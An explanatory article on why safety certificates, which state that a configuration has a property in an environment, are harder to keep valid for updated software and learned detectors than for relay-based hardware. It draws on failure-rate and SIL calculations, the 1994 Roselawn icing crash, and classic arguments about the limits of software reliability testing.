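# Why software with changing models is harder to certify as safe than fixed hardware, and what certificates assume about the environment

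## What does a safety certificate say, and when does it stop being true?

A safety certificate is an independent body's statement that a given configuration of a product meets stated safety requirements under stated conditions. The configuration is the exact version of the hardware, software, model and settings that the certificate covers. Vehicle lifts, presses and the sensors that stop a machine when someone comes too close can all be certified this way. Such certificates suit machines that leave the factory finished and then work for years in surroundings arranged for them. Software is harder to certify because its makers release new versions after the sale, and the computers and networks around it change too. Models that have learned their behaviour from data are harder still, because engineers struggle to trace the effects of an update and to specify the conditions in which the model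 works well.

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the difference. A robot carries goods along warehouse aisles and must stop for people. One design uses a fixed light curtain, a row of light beams between a sender and a receiver, wired to relays (electrically operated switches). When a body blocks a beam, the relays open and the robot stops. The other design uses a camera and a person detector, software that has learned from examples what people look like and that triggers the stop. Version 1.0 of the detector is certified for indoor aisles with at least 200 lux of light (lux measures the light falling on a surface), a robot speed of at most 1.5 metres per second, and one robot per aisle.

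### From a hazard to a certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the older machinery directive on 20 January 2027, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of an injury. The moving robot is a hazard even when nobody is near it. The risk depends on how often people walk the aisles and how hard the robot would hit them. Intended use means use in line with the manufacturer's instructions, but the manufacturer must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker ducking into an aisle to pick up a dropped parcel.

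The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the fairly settled order in which engineers turn hazards into safety requirements. They list the hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and choose safeguards. Then they write the safety requirements, which state what each safeguard must do, how reliably it must do it, and how to test it. The robot's main requirement might be to stop before touching a person who is in its way.

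Somebody then has to show that the product meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, calls this conformity assessment. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Certification is the same kind of statement issued by a third party, called a certification body, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. In EU law, a notified body is an assessment organisation that has gone through the official notification procedure. According to the standard, neither a declaration nor a certification in itself gives anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

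In EU type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documentation and examines a specimen that represents the planned production, rather than every unit. The certificate covers later units only if they match the type, which the manufacturer has to ensure. Software copies match easily, since every copy of version 1.0 is identical, but version 1.0 may not stay in use for long.

For complex products, the assessors also need an argument that connects the tests to the claim of safety. Engineers call this a safety case, and define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), UK Ministry of Defence guidance for defence projects, uses nearly the same definition, taken from a defence standard. It calls for evidence that the product meets its safety requirements,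 and that those requirements are the right ones and match the system as built. A project may go ahead with limits on use while some safety information is missing, but the person responsible should then consider how users will learn of the limits, how anyone will enforce them, and whether several limits together might make matters worse. The same questions apply to the detector's four conditions, since a limit of one robot per aisle, for example, can't protect people if the night shift doesn't know about it.

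### The form of the statement

Without its letterhead and signatures, a certificate comes down to one sentence:

*Configuration C has property P in environment E, on the evidence available at time t.*

The parts are easy to find in an EU type-examination certificate. It must identify the product by type number (C) and state that the type complies with the applicable safety requirements (P). It must also list any conditions of its issue, which is one place E can appear, and give its dates of issue and expiry.

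Researchers on software certification use a similar scheme. In *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues define a certification model with three elements: a property, a target of certification, and a procedure for collecting evidence, such as a set of test cases. An accredited laboratory carries out the procedure, and the certificate is issued if the evidence supports the property. They observe that context affects the properties of learned systems, but their model has no separate element for the environment, and certifying a machine that moves among people requires one.

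| Part of the statement | Light curtain | Camera with learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| C, configuration | Curtain, relays and wiring of one type | Camera, detector version 1.0, settings |
| P, property | Robot stops when a body blocks a beam | Robot stops when a person is in its way |
| E, environment | People can reach the robot only through the beams | Indoor aisles, at least 200 lux, robot speed at most 1.5 m/s, one robot per aisle |
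| Evidence at time t | Failure rates of the parts, environmental tests | Results on test images, trials in aisles |

The robot's speed is listed under E because the certificate is for the detector, and the robot is part of the detector's environment. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 15 centimetres for every tenth of a second between a person coming into view and the brakes acting. If a technician raises the speed limit, the robot may no longer stop in time, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

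The certificate gives no assurance about conditions outside E. The detector may work well in a darker aisle, but nobody has shown that it does. However, a manufacturer cannot make its task easy by defining E as narrowly as it likes. The European Union applies its machinery requirements both to the conditions the manufacturer foresees and to foreseeable abnormal situations, which would presumably include a failed lamp.

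### What a learned detector is

A learned model is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The detector combines an image's brightness and colour values with its parameters through many arithmetic steps to produce a score for whether a person is present. In training, a program runs the model on example images labelled by people and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the scores match the labels better. Retraining repeats this process, usually with new images added, and produces new parameters and therefore a new configuration.

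Developers test the trained model on images that were not used in training, called test data. They keep these images separate because a model can do very well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. Test results are a large part of the evidence behind a certificate for such a model, but they indicate how well it will work in the warehouse only to the extent that the test images resemble what the camera will record there.

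A locked model keeps its parameters fixed between released versions. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines it in its glossary as a model that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting its parameters during use, so the same image may get one answer in March and another in April. Version 1.0 of the warehouse detector is locked. If its makers had let it retrain itself every night on the day's images, the warehouse would no longer have been using version 1.0 by the second morning, and C in the certificate would describe a model no longer in use.

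EU machinery law treats some learning systems as a separate category. Its list of products that need particular assessment procedures includes protective devices that detect people, which covers the light curtain. A separate part of the list covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One ground for placing a product in that part is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. A continuously learning detector plainly belongs there, but it is less clear whether a locked one does, because the regulation's article of definitions does not define "self-evolving".

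Locking the model settles what C is, but P is still hard to define. Engineers can write a specification for a relay and check the relay against it. For a learned component, as the National Academies point out, the training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. "Person" has no definition in terms of pixels. Anisetti and colleagues conclude that properties of learned systems need a statistical definition. In the warehouse, that would mean a claim about what share of people the detector finds, whereas the light curtain's makers can claim that a blocked beam opens the relay unless a part has failed. Anisetti and colleagues add that such models are opaque, which makes it hard to design a procedure for collecting evidence.

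### Three ways to lapse

The most straightforward way for a certificate to lapse is for C to change. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, is strict about this. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a product that moves from v1.0 to v1.0.1, after which the certificate does not apply to the new version. EU machinery law is a little looser. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect conformity or the validity of the certificate, and each of these needs additional approval. In both cases the old certificate is still true of the old version, but it no longer describes the product in use.

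The environment can change while the product stays the same. The warehouse might fit dimmer lamps to save electricity, or put a second robot in the aisle before a holiday rush. A light curtain has the same problem, since moving a rack can let people walk round the beams. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the Common Criteria rules for certificates after a change, treats a certified product in a new operational environment as a changed product, so the developer has to analyse the effect on the earlier evaluation. That is sensible, but it depends on the developer hearing of the change, and a caretaker who replaces lamps does not tell the detector's maker.

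New knowledge can also invalidate a certificate, even if neither the product nor its surroundings have changed. Suppose an accident investigator finds that the test images showed people standing and walking but hardly any crouching, and that version 1.0 often misses people who crouch. The detector was just as unsafe on the day it was certified. Of the three kinds of lapse, this is the most serious for the certificate as a statement, because the sentence about C, P and E was wrong, or at least had less support than its readers believed. The light curtain can have the same problem, for instance if someone discovers that a shiny pallet reflects a beam around a body.

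Security certifiers handle this case through re-assessment, which under the CCDB rules means testing an unchanged product against attacks that have appeared since its certification. Small product changes go through maintenance, a separate and lighter procedure that gives no assurance against newly discovered attacks. A certificate can therefore correctly list a product's latest patch but rest on an attack analysis that is years old. The rules have since been updated to version 3.1, dated February 2024, according to the Swedish certification body in CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), but the Japanese scheme still described re-assessment in the same way in September 2025, in IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. Security is an extreme case because attackers look for whatever the evaluators missed. In machine safety, new knowledge tends to come from accidents, near misses and better test methods.

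Regulators give certificates an end date in case they stop being true without anyone noticing. An EU type-examination certificate for machinery lasts at most five years. The notified body renews it without new tests if the manufacturer confirms that the product, the standards applied to it and the state of the art have not changed, and the body agrees. The manufacturer does not have to confirm anything about the surroundings in which customers use the machine. The instructions for use cover those surroundings, and following the instructions is largely the customer's responsibility.

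A five-year expiry date suits software poorly, because software can change on any day before then. Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena, in *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, propose monitoring the system continuously. Their certificate can be valid, suspended, superseded or revoked. New code, unusual behaviour or a newly found vulnerability suspends it until an analysis shows which tests to repeat. They compared this with a scheme that reacts only to code changes, using data from three online services, each built from several dozen small programs, with simulated changes added. In one setting, their method caught 99 per cent of the changes and the older, code-only scheme caught 67 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the set-up, in which about a third of the changes affected behaviour but not code. Still, the result shows how much a certifier can miss by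 watching only the version number. The idea may not carry over to machinery, because the warehouse would have to park its robot or run it uncertified until the tests were done.

In acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), the cryptographer Jörn Müller-Quade complains that certification is often too slow, and that firms sometimes leave IT systems unchanged because recertifying them would cost too much. A known fault can therefore stay in use because fixing it would require recertification. He wants certificates for AI that take constant change into account and stay valid regardless of technological progress. Taken literally, this requires more than a certificate for one configuration at one time. Either the certificate has to cover a range of future versions or somebody has to keep renewing the evidence.

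If both warehouse designs receive true certificates on the same morning, which parts of each certificate will stay true, and for how long?

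## Why can fixed hardware be certified from failure rates and environmental tests?

The light curtain's certificate depends on how often its parts fail and on how they behave in heat, vibration and electrical interference. Engineers can measure both in advance because the parts are physical objects of a fixed type. A relay made next year will wear in much the same way as one tested today.

### Failures at random times

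Each time a relay switches, a small spark wears its contacts. After enough wear, the contacts may weld together, and the relay can no longer open. This is a random hardware failure, which results from physical degradation at a time engineers can predict only statistically. A systematic fault, by contrast, is a mistake in specification, design or code that causes failure whenever its triggering condition occurs.

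The distinction between random and systematic failures comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that use electrical and electronic equipment. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a post to a mailing list on system safety, calls the definition of random failure incomplete and gives the example that stray photons can change a bit in a computer's memory without any wear. This objection matters little for relays, which have no memory.

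The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If λ is constant, the probability that a relay is still working after t hours is e^(−λt). For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a relay has a 99.1 per cent chance of surviving its first year of 8,760 hours. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, or about 114 years, which means that in a large group of relays in the main part of their working lives, about one in 114 fails each year. Nobody expects a single relay to last 114 years. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that a constant rate would be odd for people, because a person's chance of dying soon would not depend on age.

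Real failure rates change with age, and engineers usually draw them as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high as manufacturing defects and installation mistakes cause early failures, stays low and roughly level during the part's useful life, and rises again as the part wears out. A constant λ describes only the level period. Manufacturers can run new units for a while to find those that fail early, and owners can replace old ones before the rate climbs. A constant rate suits electronics better than mechanical parts, so Lundteigen suggests assuming one only over a short period and then estimating the rate again.

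One relay will probably work for its whole service life, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about the failure rate λ. Ten thousand relays running for a year add up to 87.6 million hours. If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 88 of them should fail, and chance would usually shift that count by no more than ten or so. An estimate of λ from that count would be accurate to roughly ten per cent, provided that the relays are alike, do similar work and fail independently.

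Smaller groups give less certain failure rates. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a plant has 35 valves of one kind and finds one hidden failure in three years. One failure in 919,800 valve-hours gives a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the upper end of a 70 per cent confidence interval is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The plant can improve the estimate by combining it with the engineers' earlier estimate. If they had expected 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a cautious upper figure of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, the combined estimate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. This makes sense only while the valve design stays the same, so that each year of use adds to the evidence from earlier years.

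### From a failure rate to a safety level

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A safety function is a single task, such as stopping the robot when a body blocks a beam. A failure is dangerous if it prevents that task. A relay that opens without cause has also failed, but safely, because the robot stops. For functions that work continuously or have to act more than about once a year, each level has a permitted range of dangerous failures per hour.

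| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A SIL certificate requires more than a low failure rate. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that a higher SIL also brings stricter requirements for hardware design, software, procedures and tools.

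Suppose the light curtain cuts the robot's power through one relay channel, with a dangerous failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate is on the boundary between two bands, and the standard counts it as SIL 1. Adding a second relay in series lets either relay cut the power, so the function fails only when both have failed.

The two relays may fail separately. If a technician tests both once a year and replaces any that have failed, a hidden failure lasts at most T = 8,760 hours. With a failure rate of λ per hour, the probability that a given relay fails during the year is about λT, and the probability that both do is about (λT)². Dividing the second probability by T gives an average rate of λ²T double failures per hour.

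A single event, such as a power surge or an overheated cabinet, may also disable both relays. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and write β for the share of a relay's failures that are of this kind. With β at 2 per cent, common causes disable the pair at a rate of βλ, which leaves each relay a rate of (1−β)λ for failures of its own. Together:

*Dangerous failures per hour ≈ βλ + ((1−β)λ)²T*

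*= 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ + (0.98 × 10⁻⁶)² × 8,760*

*≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸*

The pair is therefore in the SIL 3 band. A thousand such robots would together have about one dangerous failure every four years, and that failure would hurt someone only if a person got in the robot's way before a technician found the fault.

Common causes make up about 70 per cent of the total. Without them the result would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁸, in the SIL 4 band. A third relay of the same type would barely help, because it would nearly eliminate the second term but leave βλ unchanged.

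The value of β therefore matters a great deal, but common-cause failures are rare and there is little data on them. Machine builders can estimate β with a checklist from IEC 62061, a machinery standard, which gives points for measures such as separate cables and different technologies in the two channels. Two items, worth nine points each, cover the environment. The first requires that the parts always work within the range of temperature, humidity, dust and vibration over which they have passed tests, and the second that they are immune to electromagnetic interference. Lundteigen's example subsystem scores 77 points, which corresponds to a β of 2 per cent. Without the two environmental items it would score 59 points, β would be 5 per cent, and the light curtain's result would double to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation therefore depends on assumptions about conditions in the warehouse as well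 as on the relays.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is due to replace the 2010 edition. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and its new text on hardware includes requirements on common-cause failures.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only the two relays, so engineers have to add the failure rates of the sender, the receiver, the wiring and the brakes. It also omits failures that the system's self-checks detect, on the assumption that the robot then stops. It assumes that λ is constant and that the yearly test finds every hidden failure and leaves the relays as good as new. Real tests can miss some failures, for instance because a technician can't reproduce the conditions of a real emergency.

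Failure rates also leave out systematic faults. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though it works perfectly. A light curtain at the wrong height would have the same problem, but its relays would still be rated at 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

The most doubtful number may be the failure rate, λ. For one model of pressure transmitter, the manufacturer gives 32 to 41 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours. A handbook based on operating experience in the petroleum industry gives 2,000 for pressure transmitters in general, about 50 to 60 times as many. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers receive little feedback after the guarantee expires and often exclude failures caused by installation or use. If the light curtain's relays failed ten times as often as their maker expected, the result would rise to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the pair would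 drop from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

Hardware certification has a weakness, because the certified failure rate can be badly wrong for a particular site. But owners can discover the error by counting failures, then test more often or buy better relays.

### Testing a few points in a range

A laboratory cannot test a relay at every temperature, so it tests at the lowest and highest temperatures the manufacturer wants to allow, and perhaps at a few in between. Engineers then assume that the relay works across the whole range. This assumption relies on physical continuity, meaning that a small change in conditions usually causes only a small change in behaviour. As a relay's coil warms up, its electrical resistance rises a little and its magnetic pull weakens a little. If the relay works at 0 and at 50 degrees Celsius, a failure at 23 would be very strange.

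Physical systems can also change abruptly. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and a bracket may shake violently at one vibration frequency but hardly at all at frequencies on either side. Engineers know about many of these abrupt changes and look for them, for example by sweeping slowly through the frequency range instead of testing only its two ends.

Safety margins allow for smaller surprises. Builders choose parts that can withstand more than they should ever have to. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, defines the margin as the gap between average strength (μS) and average load (μL), divided by their combined spread:

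*SM = (μS − μL) / √(σS² + σL²)*

Suppose a type of bracket can bear 1,000 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 60, and the load on it averages 600 newtons, with a standard deviation of 80. The combined standard deviation is 100 newtons, so the average strength exceeds the average load by a margin of 4 standard deviations. If strength and load both follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength in about three cases in 100,000. If the average load is 5 per cent heavier than planned, the margin shrinks to 3.7. A small error in the planned load therefore makes the bracket somewhat less safe but does not by itself cause it to fail.

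### Keeping conditions inside the tested range

Continuity and margins justify a claim about the tested range and a little beyond it, so someone has to make sure that the product stays there. Aviation does this largely by testing equipment for the harsh places where it will work. The standard tests are in *Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment*, which the American standards body RTCA publishes as DO-160 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-14. They cover conditions such as temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The manufacturer picks test categories to match the equipment's place in the aircraft, since a box near an engine shakes more than one in the cabin. The conditions in which the equipment has passed are its test envelope, and the aircraft's designers have to install it somewhere that stays within that envelope.

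Such standards can serve for a long time because conditions such as the cold at high altitude stay the same even as equipment changes. DO-160G was published in 2010, and fifteen years later EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) listed its successor, ED-14H, as still under development.

Factories and warehouses more often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. A fence along the aisle lets people reach the robot only through the beams. Guards keep hands away from moving parts, and a heater can keep a control cabinet above freezing. An inspector can check these measures with a tape measure or a thermometer, instead of having to predict what people or the weather might do. Where robots and people share the floor without a fence, more of the safety claim depends on how people behave.

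### Roselawn, 1994

Even fixed hardware ages, and it can contain design faults. Lundteigen mentions two shutdown valves that both fail to close because each has the same undersized actuator. Engineers use identical parts to gather failure statistics, but those parts can also share a design fault. Hardware can also encounter conditions in which nobody tested it.

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184 was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to continue to Chicago. The aircraft, an ATR 72, was certified for flight in icing conditions and had de-icing boots along the front edges of its wings to shed ice as it formed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the aircraft went out of control as it began to descend. All 68 people on board died.

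The aircraft had been flying in and out of freezing drizzle and freezing rain. AOPA, an association of American pilots, explains that large droplets run back along the wing before they freeze. On flight 4184 they formed a ridge of ice behind the boots, which could not remove it there. The ridge lay in front of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wing tips that control roll. The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002) reports that the crew, who did not know about the ridge, retracted the wing flaps for the descent. As the wing's angle to the airflow increased past 5 degrees, the ailerons moved without any command and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right, and the pilots could not recover.

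The investigators found that the aircraft's certification, equipment and maintenance complied with federal regulations. They found no structural or system failure that could have caused or contributed to the crash, so even perfectly accurate failure rates would not have predicted it.

The icing certification relied on an envelope in Appendix C of the US design rules for large aircraft, which describes icing clouds by measures such as drop size and water content. The envelope did not include freezing drizzle or freezing rain. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defined freezing drizzle as water drops below freezing point with a median diameter of 50 to 300 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and freezing rain as anything larger. Some of the drops around flight 4184 were as large as 2,000 microns. Configuration C may well have had property P in environment E, but the aircraft was flying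 outside E.

A certification review after the accident acknowledged that pilots had few means of telling when they had entered conditions worse than those in the certification rules. Later tests, in which an ATR flew behind a tanker aircraft spraying water, confirmed that ice on the cockpit's side windows is a sign of freezing drizzle or rain. The pilots of flight 4184 had not been trained to look for it. Drop size can be measured, but nobody on board had a measurement of it.

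The NTSB and ATR disagreed about how much the accident was due to conditions outside the certification envelope. In 1996 the NTSB included in the probable cause that ATR had not told airlines enough about the known effects of freezing precipitation. ATR and the French aviation authority asked it to reconsider. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, argued that the flight had gone well beyond the certification envelope of any aircraft, and that authorities and industry worldwide had not sufficiently recognised the dangers of freezing drizzle. In 2002 the NTSB revised its statement. The probable cause now mentions drops that exceeded the envelope. The NTSB moved ATR's inadequate response to earlier incidents to the contributing factors, alongside failings by the French and American regulators.

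ATR's position has some merit because no manufacturer had to show that its aircraft could fly safely in such weather, but the envelope is a weak excuse for a company that had evidence of trouble outside it. The NTSB found that, before the crash, ATR had shown that ice behind the boots could make the ailerons unstable. Warwick reports in the aviation press that the American and French investigators agreed that five earlier incidents with the smaller ATR 42 had also happened outside the envelope. The NTSB had made recommendations on aircraft icing as early as 1981, and it concluded that the accident might not have occurred if the FAA had acted on them more positively.

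The NTSB judged certification under Appendix C inadequate. It said nobody should certify an aircraft for icing more severe than the icing in its certification tests, unless the manufacturer can demonstrate safety in some other way. In November 2014, twenty years after the crash, the FAA added Appendix O to the US rules to cover freezing drizzle and freezing rain. For the new aircraft designs that it covers, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft can fly safely in all or a stated part of these conditions, or at least that the crew can detect them and get out safely. The testing methods are still developing. *NASA Tests New Probes To Improve SLD Icing Certification Data* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that NASA completed a series of large-droplet tests in June 2026 to help validate tools for Appendix O certification.

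A hardware certificate also rests on environment assumptions, which are conditions outside the product that must hold for its safety claim to apply. At Roselawn the assumption was wrong from the start, because freezing drizzle had existed long before anyone wrote Appendix C. Engineers could still correct it. They took twenty years to describe the drizzle's droplet sizes, imitate it with a tanker and write it into a rule, and the drizzle did not change in that time. Most of the light curtain's assumptions are easier to check. A warehouse manager can read the temperature in the aisle and walk along the fence looking for gaps, and will usually find that neither has changed much since the year before.

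## Why is ordinary software harder, and what does a changing IT environment add?

Suppose the warehouse replaces the light curtain's relays with a small safety computer. Its hand-coded program reads the beams and the robot's speed and decides how hard to brake. The programmer wrote one braking rule for speeds below 0.8 metres per second and another for speeds above it, but forgot to cover exactly 0.8. If somebody blocks a beam while the robot is moving at that speed, neither rule applies and the robot drives on.

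This is a systematic fault, meaning it was present at delivery and didn't come from wear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli remark that in this sense a program is either correct or incorrect, and it is meaningless to talk about its reliability. But inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures do too. If a program handles K inputs an hour, and each has the same small probability p of triggering a fault, the probability of a failure within t hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt). This is the relay formula with Kp in place of λ.

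A relay's λ depends mostly on the relay and its load, whereas p depends on which inputs the program receives. If the robot rarely travels at exactly 0.8 metres per second, the fault may stay hidden for years. If a manager then sets 0.8 as the speed limit, the robot will spend much of the day at that speed, and the next person to cross the beams will be in danger even though the program hasn't changed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure a program's reliability in one environment and use that to predict its reliability in another.

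### Copies fail together

A second relay channel made the light curtain much safer because only 2 per cent of relay failures affected both channels. But two safety computers running the same program read the same speed and fail at the same moment. The share of failures that affect both, β, is then close to 1, and the formula gives the pair a failure rate of about λ, the same as for one computer. The second computer still helps if the first one's circuits fail, but it does not protect against the forgotten speed.

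Separate teams could each write a version of the program from the same specification, and the computers could vote on each output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Separate versions do improve reliability, but engineers can't predict by how much.

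### Small changes with large effects

A relay that works at 0 and 50 degrees will almost certainly work at 23, but the braking program works at 0.79 and 0.81 metres per second and fails at 0.80. Tests at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second would all pass. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers cannot rely on continuity when they validate software. Safety margins don't help much either, because no load would bring the braking program gradually closer to failure.

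The length of a code change is also a poor guide to its effect. In many programming languages, "below 0.8" and "0.8 or below" differ by a single character. Adding that character removes the fault, and accidentally deleting it in a later version would bring the fault back.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that moving safety functions from software into hardware usually solves nothing, because design faults come from complexity, and a circuit that did everything the program does would be about as hard to check. They concede that building in hardware may force designers to keep things simple. The relays in the light curtain are easy to certify partly because they do so little.

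### What testing can show

The usual target for the most critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini find this reasonable. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

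Black-box testing means giving a program inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside. The best possible result is that it runs for some time t₀ without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who began with no opinion about the program should then give it this probability of running for a further time t without failure:

*R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

When t = t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing first, or about 114,000 years. Earlier experience with similar programs could shorten the test, but not by much. Observers who can test for only 1,000 hours, and want an even chance of a million, must more or less believe before testing that the program can run that long without failure.

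Butler and Finelli reach the same order of magnitude with a different calculation. They allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, so the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies running at once, testers would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

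Skipping the idle time between inputs speeds up testing only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Testers can also repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examine, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first six faults. The aviation target corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and faults that rarely cause failures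 can remain for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Fixing a fault can also introduce new ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that, after many fixes, some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better. After each fix, the program must again run for a long time without failing before testers can be confident that the fix introduced no new fault.

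These arguments matter less for modest targets. By the same formula, the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, requires about 11 years of failure-free running, which a dozen robots could complete in a year if they met a realistic variety of situations. The upper limit of SIL 3 requires about 1,140 years, or more than a thousand robots running for a year. A large manufacturer might manage that, but it would have to leave the program unchanged throughout.

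A mathematical proof can cover every input, including a speed of exactly 0.8, without a long test. Proof tools have improved much since 1993, but one of Littlewood and Strigini's reservations still applies. A proof concerns a formal description of the program and its environment, and that description may be wrong. If the specification omitted the speed of 0.8, a proof that the program meets the specification would not reveal the problem.

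### Certifying the way people work

The standards therefore mainly regulate how people develop software. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, assigns each program a level according to how serious its failure would be, and developers must meet more objectives at higher levels. They write requirements, trace each one to the code and to tests, have independent reviewers check the work, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

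IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, likewise prescribes development techniques for each SIL. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the software part also recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, while another part of the standard says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Both standards also require developers to control the configuration by freezing each release under its own version number, together with its requirements and test results. Before changing a release, developers analyse the impact by working out which requirements, code and tests the change could affect. For the forgotten speed, the change is one comparison in the braking rules. The developers would review everything that uses those rules and repeat the braking tests, but probably not the tests of the robot's battery display.

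Littlewood and Strigini object that good development practice is only indirect evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose a method has produced n products and all of them reached the required reliability. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the projects were alike and that all ten products are known to have succeeded. Establishing that for a target of 10⁻⁹ would take an enormous amount of service. They also complain that an earlier edition of the aviation standard required a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a method that was not sufficient.

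The best counterargument comes from service records. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex software has proved very reliable across many copies. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. This record shows that careful developers can produce dependable software, but it is weaker evidence for a certifier, who has to decide before a product has a record. Downtime is also different from dangerous failure, and three minutes a year is far from a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

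The more cautious approach is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. In the warehouse, such a mechanism would be a relay that cuts the power whenever a beam is blocked, regardless of the program's output.

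### From the machine hall to the network

If the warehouse connects the safety computer to the network so that the robot can receive orders, the computer's environment also includes an operating system, libraries (ready-made code from other developers) and other computers. The temperature in a machine hall may stay within a known range for decades, but an operating system's maker may release security patches every month, and a patch can change how quickly the system passes a beam signal to the braking program. Someone outside the warehouse can therefore change the environment in which the braking program was certified, even though the program itself stays the same.

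Attackers also undermine the statistical model. The failure rate Kp is based on the assumption that inputs arrive independently of the program's faults, but an attacker looks for an input that triggers a fault and then sends it repeatedly. A fault that would cause an error once in 5,000 years by chance can then cause one every minute, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that the software will withstand an attack.

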